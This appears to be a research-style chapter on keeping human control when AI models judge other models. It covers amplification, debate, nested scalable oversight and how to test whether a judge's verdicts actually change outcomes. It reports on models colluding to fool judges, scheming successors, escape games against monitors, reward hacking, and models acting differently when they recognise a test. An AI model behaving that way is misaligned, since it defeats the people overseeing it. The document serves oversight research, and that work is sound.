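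## Which decisions people keep when models do the judging

In many of these experiments the judge was a model, and under several proposals models would eventually do almost all of the judging. People would stop giving verdicts and would instead set the rules that model judges follow.

In a 2019 online discussion of iterated amplification with Wei Dai, Evan Hubinger (evhub) said he expected "the human to drop out of the process fairly quickly", because the person is useful mainly until the model learns to break questions down properly. After that, the model would consult copies of itself.

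In the version Hubinger described, training reduces this gap:

gap = average over questions x of ‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖

M(x) is the model's own answer to x, and Amp(M)(x) is the amplified system's answer. At first, the amplified system is a person, H, consulting copies of M, so H helps produce every answer that M learns to match. Later, M takes H's place and consults the copies itself, so H no longer contributes to any of those answers.

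### What still carries the person's standards

Once H has left, H's standards are preserved mainly in what M has learned about how H splits questions and combines answers. That might be enough if M imitated H perfectly. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes this ideal case, in which a person consults a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they could also consult such a machine, and so on without end. The post offers this as the best precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also calls it "pretty problematic".

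In practice, imitation has errors, and H is no longer there to correct them. Suppose H, planning the city's transit system, gives safety a weight of 1, and each round of training leaves M's weight 2% below its target. While H combines the answers, the target is always 1 and M's weight stays at 0.98. After H leaves, the target is whatever weight M already has, so ten more rounds reduce it to 0.80 (0.98¹¹). Real errors might partly cancel out, but H would also have lost the ability to change the standard. If H decided that safety should count double, M's judgments wouldn't reflect this until a developer brought H back or trained M on new examples.

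In addition to imitation, Hubinger wanted the amplified system to look inside the next few models in training and check that they were doing the right thing. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), he explained that testing a model's behaviour can prove it has a property only if every input is tried, whereas an overseer who understands the model's workings could verify the property by inspection. Someone has to choose which property to verify. Hubinger wanted one that an amplified overseer could verify fairly easily and that training could find, but he had no definition of corrigibility that satisfied him.

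Dai doubted that the inspections would keep up. They work only if training changes the model gradually enough that some earlier model, with help, can still understand the current one. Dai thought a future training method might jump straight to the end of a search, as people sometimes do when they see where it is heading. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Dai also raised the concern that a person who changes their mind because of an AI system's arguments may no longer be in control and may not realise it.

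### From judge to rule-maker

Google DeepMind's debate team described a similar role for people in an August 2026 blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In the team's account, people use their judgement to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, "not to directly evaluate AI outputs". The team expects current AI systems to provide the reward for training the next generation, partly because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person can judge quickly.

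A single rule, the critic's word limit, kept the solver's accuracy from collapsing without anyone correcting a verdict. The team could see the collapse because it had the right answers, but on a question of taste or policy, someone would have had to read the transcripts to find out whether the critic deserved to win.

The rules also assume that the debaters compete. The team acknowledges that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so it wants to start debate training before they become misaligned.

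Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the human role in AI safety research might shrink. At first, people set the goals, interpret the experiments and put together the overall safety assessment. Later, AI agents invent methods and measures and write more and more of the assessment, using concepts that people may not recognise. The human researchers then evaluate the results, give broad direction and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

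A funding body has real power over which projects exist but much less over the choices made inside them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even apparently routine work involves many such choices. An agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the tests, how to interpret a run and how to present the results. The agent can end up making these decisions without anyone having chosen to delegate them, and they determine what the funder reads.

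The funder may also struggle to spot mistakes. Agents can make errors that a human researcher probably wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model work out it is being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes errors that reviewers miss. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but they abandoned the idea after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. In safety research, the correction may come too late if the error has already led to the release of a dangerous system.

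Some arguments may be too difficult for any reviewer to evaluate. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People would have to decide without being able to tell whether the physics is right. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the system could do.

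### When each model judges the next

Bowkis and colleagues sketch a chain of assessments. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Each assessment must also show that people will be able to check the new agent's research well enough to rely on it when assessing the next agent.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would hold. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. They studied single stages of this process through four games between language models:

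- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify the enemy among them.
- **Debate:** a judge tries to pick the correct side.
- **Backdoor Code:** an overseer looks for a hidden fault in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI system from escaping.

Each model received an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. The ratings give the overseer's chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

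A player has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then estimated how a model's rating in each game rises with its general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

All five stages have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply, as they did for the five links between a verdict and an outcome. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain again succeeds about 59% of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 97.9% of the time.

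A developer can make each stage easier by adding more of them, because each overseer then faces an opponent closer to its own ability. But every added stage is another chance to fail. In one of the paper's examples, the final opponent is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. At equal ability the overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game, and ability helps both sides equally. With n equal stages, the opponent's lead in each is 500/n − 200. The formula then gives these results:

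| Stages | Opponent's lead in each stage | Each stage succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | −100 | 64% | 11% |

Two stages work best here, and the chain still fails more than four times in five.

Engels and colleagues calculated success rates for their own games at a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages. The rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fell further for stronger opponents. Debate looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

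These rates are not forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues played only single stages and calculated the chains from the fitted curves. The deceptive models had been told to deceive, and all of the models are now well behind the best ones. Multiplying 90% by itself once per stage gives the chain's exact success rate if 90% is the chance that a stage succeeds after all the earlier ones have, using the overseer that those stages produced. If a developer instead tests five stages separately and each succeeds 90% of the time, the chain could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two stages ever fail together, to 90%, if all five always fail together.

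A developer who repeats the process takes the risk again each time. Engels and colleagues suggest expressing the cumulative risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having had no failures drops to 50%. If each chain has a 5% chance of failing and the developer runs one every three months, the half-life is about 13.5 chains, or three years and four months.

The model measures whether overseers win, not whether they apply the standard a person set at the start. A person might judge only the first overseer directly, so the standard affects the last overseer only if every later round of training preserves it.

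Errors might also shrink along the chain. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first trusted AI systems are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser than they are, so small early faults would disappear over time. The post expresses fair confidence that something like this exists but uncertainty about how hard it is to reach. In Engels and colleagues' calculation, a failed stage ends the chain, so later models cannot repair it. Much of the disagreement about nested oversight is therefore about whether a slightly faulty overseer can recognise and correct its own kind of fault in the next model. Neither work tests this on a real chain.

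### Whether one rule can replace thousands of verdicts

The argument for having people write rules instead of judging individual cases is strong when there are too many cases for them to review. Suppose a company's AI system handles 100,000 contracts a year, and 8,000 of them let a supplier raise prices without notice. A reviewer who reads 5,000 contracts at random and rejects every such clause will stop about 400. If the reviewer instead writes a rule against these clauses and the model judges apply it correctly 95% of the time, they will stop 7,600.

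But the models have to interpret the rule as the reviewer meant it. Suppose they decide that a message on the supplier's website counts as notice, and this excuses 5,600 of the 8,000 contracts. An auditor who reads 200 contracts at random will find about 11 of the wrongly excused ones and will probably notice the problem. If a different misreading excuses only 80 contracts, the same audit has about a 15% chance of including one. The reviewer who read 5,000 contracts would have seen about four of those 80.

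Mistakes in the rule itself spread just as widely. If the rule wrongly forbids a harmless clause, thousands of contracts could be lost, rather than the one lost when a reviewer wrongly rejects that clause.

Auditing also requires human verdicts, since an auditor has to decide whether each sampled result is right. Someone who replaces 10,000 quick verdicts with 100 audits can spend a hundred times as long on each. The extra time helps with a long contract, but it may not help with physics that no person can follow.

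Finally, somebody has to be able to act on what the audit finds. If the company has already signed the contracts, finding the misreading protects only later ones. Acting in time is harder when AI systems work fast. Redwood Research estimates that systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. In the day it takes an auditor to confirm a fault, such a system could do a month of human work based on it, unless the auditor can pause the system first.

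Redwood Research nevertheless argues that refusing to hand over decisions will become less and less practical as AI systems improve. If developers are in a great hurry, Redwood thinks their best option is probably to hand over almost everything to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed. It also warns that doing so in a rush "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be much better. Developers can hand over some tasks and keep others. For example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later AI systems can be trusted with them, though Redwood expects human work to become too slow eventually.

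### Decisions to keep with people

Redwood Research wants people to keep the long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how the world should be governed, even after a full handover. It also wants some group of people, or an institution that people run, to remain able to correct the AI systems. A developer using model judges today needs a more specific list of the decisions people keep, with evidence that each one still makes a difference.

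| Decision to keep | Evidence that it has an effect |
|---|---|
| What counts as good work | When people reword a rule in a trial run, verdicts change on the cases it covers and stay the same elsewhere |
| How the judging works, including word limits and how verdicts combine | A trial with and without a new rule gives different results, as the critic's word limit did |
| What the auditors examine | Auditors choose their own sample and find faults that colleagues have planted in it |
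| Whether a model may judge its successors | A model with a known fault fails the check and does not become a judge |
| When to pause, or return to an earlier model | Staff do it in a timed drill, before the fault would have spread |
| Who may change these rules | An AI agent tries to change one without permission, in a safe test, and fails |

In a chain where each model judges the next, the choice of which model may judge its successors needs the most care because every later stage depends on it. People should base that choice partly on evidence that neither the candidate nor its predecessor produced, such as results on tasks with known answers that neither has seen. They also need the authority to reject the candidate. If a failed check has never delayed a model, they can test whether it would by running a drill with a deliberately faulty model.

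Before a new rule takes effect, several people and the model judges should apply it separately to the same borderline contracts. If the people disagree, the rule is not clear enough for a model to apply. If the people agree but the models differ from them, the developer has found a misreading before it affects 100,000 contracts.

Some decisions will pass to the agents because nobody thought to reserve them for people. A developer can ask the agents to record every choice their instructions did not settle, such as which behaviours to test for, and people can take back the ones that matter. The agents may leave some choices out, so someone should check the record against the work itself for a few projects.

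## Measure how far changed verdicts change outcomes

A list of decisions reserved for people is useful only if those decisions affect what the system does. In a verdict-change test, a team measures this effect directly by randomly assigning comparable tasks to the judge's usual standard or a deliberately different one, then comparing what the system finally does. If the outcomes are much the same, the judge has little control, even if the verdicts are accurate.

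Accuracy can't replace this test, because a judge who always believes a good AI system will also be accurate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call that arrangement OpenTrust and propose a measure that exposes it, the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and p(false) is the same probability for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the system does better by being honest. Under OpenTrust both are 1, and the difference is zero. This check is easy to run before training, but it needs questions with known answers and doesn't measure how the verdict affects outcomes.

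### How to run the test

Suppose a company's AI system drafts contracts. A reviewer rejects drafts that let a supplier raise prices without notice, and the system revises them. To test the reviewer's control, the company could do the following:

1. Choose the outcome to measure before starting. Here it is whether the finished contract requires notice. The person who checks this should not know which standard the reviewer applied.
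2. Write a second standard that often disagrees with the first. Here it accepts price rises without notice.
3. Assign each contract request to one standard at random, and keep everything else the same. No contract from the second group goes to a customer.
4. Run some requests twice under the usual standard, to see how much outcomes vary by chance.
5. Check that the verdicts changed.
6. Compare the finished contracts.

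With 1,100 requests in each group, the results might look like this:

| | Usual standard | Lenient standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the reviewer rejects | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Finished contracts that require notice | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

The verdicts moved by 40 points and the outcomes by 5, so the change in outcomes was about an eighth of the change in verdicts (5 ÷ 40). This is a net figure. If the lenient standard removed the notice requirement from some contracts and added it to others, the two effects would partly cancel. The company can count the changes individually if it can replay a request from the same point under both standards.

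The fourth step matters because systems often give different results when nothing has changed. When Yorke ran the same classifier five times with identical settings, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels. A team that doesn't measure this variation might mistake it for an effect of the judge.

The fifth step detects judges that don't apply the new standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations about health, kept the answers fixed and reversed the criterion for judging them. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did with a Gemma model and 32.2% with a LLaMA model. Most of the expected change was lost before any verdict reached the system, so a team that looked only at outcomes would have searched for the problem in the wrong place.

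The randomly assigned groups have to stay separate. If the system remembers earlier contracts or learns from each verdict, lenient verdicts in one group will affect contracts in the other. The company then needs a separate copy of the system for each standard.

### What researchers have tried

Researchers have tried the main parts of this procedure separately. The complete version, repeated every quarter with rules for when to stop, is a proposal.

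Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) report the closest published experiment in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. A model scored candidate answers on 89 of these, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers then changed selected weights, picked the answer to each prompt with the highest new reward, and trained a model on those answers. They kept the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure the same.

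When the researchers gave more weight to conservative arguments and less to liberal ones, all three models they trained moved in that direction, even on political topics left out of training. This had little effect on how harmful the answers were. But giving more weight to fulfilling requests made answers more helpful and more harmful. A team should therefore also measure behaviour that the new standard was not meant to change.

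This was a favourable case for judge control. The candidate answers existed before the reward changed, so the model could not generate new answers to score better with the judge.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a harder case. They first trained a model to follow a set of written rules, including one against causing harm. They then trained it further, rewarding harmful answers to requests in one format. On some of the other prompts, they compared a judge rewarding helpfulness with one rewarding adherence to the rules.

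Under the helpfulness standard, the model ended up giving harmful answers about as often as a model that had never learned the rules. Under the rule-following standard, the rate rose more slowly but still reached 65%. The judge's standard made some difference, but the reward on the remaining prompts largely outweighed it. In a similar experiment on programming tasks, rewarding the rules did not reduce cheating. The first experiment also shows why it matters when the effect is measured, because a standard that delays a behaviour will seem to have a larger effect halfway through training than at the end.

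### Shuffled verdicts and changed standards

Reversing some verdicts at random tests something else, though it might seem simpler. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts allow price rises without notice, and the reviewer normally rejects exactly those. The table compares two ways of changing 100 verdicts.

| | Accepted, with the price clause | Accepted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual standard | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 |
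| 100 verdicts reversed at random | 10 of 100 | 810 of 900 |
| Price clause now allowed | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 |

After the random reversals, the reviewer still accepts 90% of drafts without the clause and only 10% of drafts with it. Training on these verdicts still strongly rewards leaving the clause out, whereas training under the changed standard doesn't reward it at all. Random reversals therefore test how well training works with a careless judge, while a changed standard tests whether the system would follow the judge's new standard.

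Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic judges and describe the effect of random errors with a simple formula:

J = 1 − share of bad answers accepted − share of good answers rejected

In the second row of the table, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the judge's signal keeps its direction but loses a fifth of its strength. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final result when the training budget is limited. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage, sometimes even if they are rare at first. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

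*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of change on arithmetic problems. Random reversals delayed learning but barely affected final accuracy. The researchers then made the judge accept any answer with a chosen feature. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one feature and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% when every verdict was correct.

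Another judge that was tested accepted wrong answers if they were close to the right one. A narrower version accepted close answers on only one side of the right one. It made fewer errors at the start, but the trained model did worse. The number of changed verdicts is therefore a poor guide to how much outcomes will change.

A third group with shuffled verdicts is still useful because it shows how much of an improvement depends on the verdicts. *Spurious Rewards* reports that training on correct verdicts raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points, while training on random rewards raised it by 21.4. Less than eight points of the gain therefore depended on which answers the judge approved. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same effect in that model, but random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse, so a team should run the comparison on its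 own model.

### How many cases the test needs

If the true difference is small, a small test will usually miss it. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates under the two standards. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a change from 80% to 75%:

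n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

| Change in the outcome | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

The test needs far fewer cases when the two standards differ sharply, because larger effects are easier to detect. The team should decide beforehand how small an effect it needs to detect.

The formula assumes independent cases. Twenty clauses from one contract are not twenty independent cases, and neither are twenty contracts that the system built from one client's template.

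### Count training runs, not answers

So far the reviewer's verdicts have affected one contract at a time. If the company uses those verdicts to train the model, it has to assign each training run as a whole to one standard, and each run counts as a single case.

If it trains one model under each standard and tests both on 1,100 contracts, it can say with some confidence whether those two models differ. But even testing each model on a million contracts wouldn't show whether the standards caused the difference, because two training runs under the same standard might have differed just as much.

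Training runs can vary widely. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model, which began at 13.5% accuracy, 16 times with random rewards. In one set of runs the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run ended at 80%. A team that did only that run would have badly misjudged what caused the improvement. Random rewards may produce unusually large swings, so a team needs to measure the variation in its own training.

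Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 1,100 test contracts per model, detecting a 5-point difference would take about eight runs under each standard. Ten times as many contracts would reduce that only to seven, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs.

The main model in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) had only eight billion parameters, yet each run took about 64 hours on a high-end AI chip. Sixteen such runs would take about 1,000 hours. A company can't retrain its largest model sixteen times for a test, so it must use a smaller one and accept that the larger one may respond differently.

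### Report an inconclusive result as inconclusive

Suppose the company has only 300 contracts in each group, and 80% require notice under the usual standard compared with 77% under the lenient one. The estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points, but the 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 3.6. So the reviewer may have no control over the outcome, or about three times as much as the estimate suggests.

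The report should give the estimate, the interval, the number of independent cases and the smallest effect that would have mattered, rather than a claim that the standards made no difference. The company can conclude that control is negligible only if the whole interval lies within limits it set in advance, such as 2 points either way.

Plesner and colleagues report that when each group of answers had a 20% chance of having all its verdicts reversed, the average score stayed within one point of normal. But the interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and they note that a statistically insignificant difference does not show that two conditions are equivalent.

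### Plant known errors

A verdict-change test doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice a real fault. To measure that, a team can plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches, much as airports have tested their security screeners for years.

Security officers who check X-rays of bags almost never see a bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The system records whether the officer spots it and gives feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few of these images to take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

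*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined a weakness in this method, which is that planted threats can look unrealistic. At one European airport, officers caught 88% of the planted threats. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. In 24%, the object looked wrongly placed or aligned, for example by seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag.

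If officers recognise fakes, the 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon. In the worst case, they catch all of the 34% that look unrealistic, and their detection rate on the realistic images is only about 82% ((0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66). They might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, because officers found two-thirds of the images realistic.

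A company that plants errors in contracts should therefore copy mistakes its system has made, and put them where the system usually makes them. It can ask reviewers now and then to guess which errors were planted. If they guess well, the planted errors are too artificial. The company must also keep a list of every planted error and remove any that remain before it sends out a contract.

Airport screening tests measure whether the officer sees the threat. To measure control, the company also has to check whether each error the reviewer rejects still ends up in the finished contract. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors but 45 of those 90 are still in the finished contracts, better reviewers won't fix those 45.

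### Audit whole outcomes

Planted errors cover only faults that someone has thought of, but an audit of finished work can find others. The company draws finished contracts at random, including those that no person reviewed, and gives them to auditors who did not help produce them. The auditors see the client's original request and judge whether the contract does what the client needed.

This fits how specialists in human oversight define success. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They also say that testing whether oversight works remains difficult and that standard methods may not be enough.

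The company can learn more from the audit by comparing its results with the pass rates for individual parts. Suppose each contract has 20 clauses, and reviewers find that 99% of clauses are sound. Faulty clauses can affect at most 20% of contracts (20 × 1%), however they are distributed. If auditors reject 30%, at least a third of the rejected contracts have some other problem. The clause reviewers may have made mistakes, two sound clauses may conflict, or something may be missing, like the pharmacy in the hospital's budget.

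### A year of results

The following invented record covers four quarters at the contract company. In the second quarter, the company adds a model that polishes drafts after the reviewer finishes with them, and it lets the model make more changes as the year goes on.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Change in verdicts under the lenient standard (points) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
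| Change in outcomes (points) | 24 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the change in outcomes | 20 to 28 | 14 to 22 | 6 to 14 | 2 to 8 |
| Share of the change that gets through | 60% | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Planted errors the reviewer catches | 82% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
| Caught errors that are gone from the final contract | 88% | 71% | 52% | 33% |
| Clauses that pass review | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
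| Whole contracts that pass an audit | 76% | 75% | 73% | 70% |

The reviewer improves every quarter on verdict accuracy, planted errors caught and clauses passed. A manager who looked only at those measures would miss that, by the fourth quarter, the polishing model has undone most of the reviewer's work. In that quarter the reviewer catches 94 of every 100 planted errors, but only about 31 are gone from the final contract (94 × 0.33), down from 72 in the first quarter. The audit results fall slowly enough that one quarter's decline could be chance.

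The company needs to choose its limits before the first test, because later it will be tempted to explain bad results away. Suppose it requires at least 30% of a change in verdicts to reach the outcome, which is 12 of the 40 points. In the third quarter, the estimate is 10 points, but the interval still includes 12, so the company should repeat the test with more contracts and give the polishing model no further powers until it has the result. In the fourth quarter, the whole interval is below 12, so the company should stop using the system for live contracts or go back to the first-quarter version.

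The company can find the cause by repeating the test with one component switched off at a time. If the effect returns without the polishing model, a simple redesign is to have the reviewer see the contract after the polishing and allow no changes afterwards. A low figure may have a harmless explanation, for example if the company deliberately moved the decision about price clauses to its legal department. The company should then test whether the legal department's standard has an effect.

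Some events should stop the system without waiting for a quarterly result:

- A contract that the reviewer rejected for a serious fault reaches a customer with the fault still in it.
- A stricter standard clearly makes outcomes less strict.
- Someone with the authority to stop the system tries to and can't.

One named person should be responsible for acting on these triggers. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

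The record also needs enough detail for an outsider to check it. Yorke proposes that public bodies write down the system's exact version and settings, the cases they tested and those they excluded, the person responsible, the triggers for action, and anything they did not test. Excluding cases can change the result considerably. When Yorke kept only the questions on which eight versions of a classifier agreed, measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though no labels changed.

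The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge, even if the written standard stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained a model on the same written criteria with each of five AI judges. The model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the judge. Switching from the lowest-scoring judge to the highest therefore raised the score about as much as training with the lowest-scoring judge did. Other changes of judge may matter less. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a much smaller judge gave results competitive with the usual judge's.

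### Limits of these measurements

A team can run a verdict-change test without knowing the right answers, but the test can't show that outcomes improve. To show that, the team needs some tasks with known answers or auditors it has good reason to trust. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward, and measuring the judge's errors on the model's own work at the start and end of training.

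Few teams can afford repeated training runs every quarter. A reasonable compromise is to test individual tasks each quarter and repeat the training runs on a small model when the reward or the judge changes. The team should record which test produced each result, because a reviewer can have strong control over single contracts but almost none over what the model learns.

**Rare harms.** Detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 cases to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 cases in each group. An audit of 300 contracts that finds no serious harm suggests only that the true rate is below about 1% (3 ÷ 300). For harms that matter at much lower rates, the team has to rely on planted errors, near misses and drills, which show whether a safeguard works in the situations someone imagined.

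If an AI system can tell a test from ordinary work, it may follow the judge only during the test. The team can make tests harder to recognise by drawing cases at random from ordinary requests and leaving the instructions and file names unchanged. It can also compare results from announced tests with audits of ordinary work. A large gap suggests that the tests no longer represent normal behaviour, though finding no gap doesn't prove that they do.

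**Measures that people or models optimise.** If the company pays managers for a high share of changed verdicts that change the outcome, they can raise that share by choosing two standards that differ only in something the system changes easily, such as a contract's layout. The reviewer would still have no influence over price clauses. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the standards and vary their subject each quarter. The results should also stay out of the model's reward, as should the tasks held back to check a judge during training.
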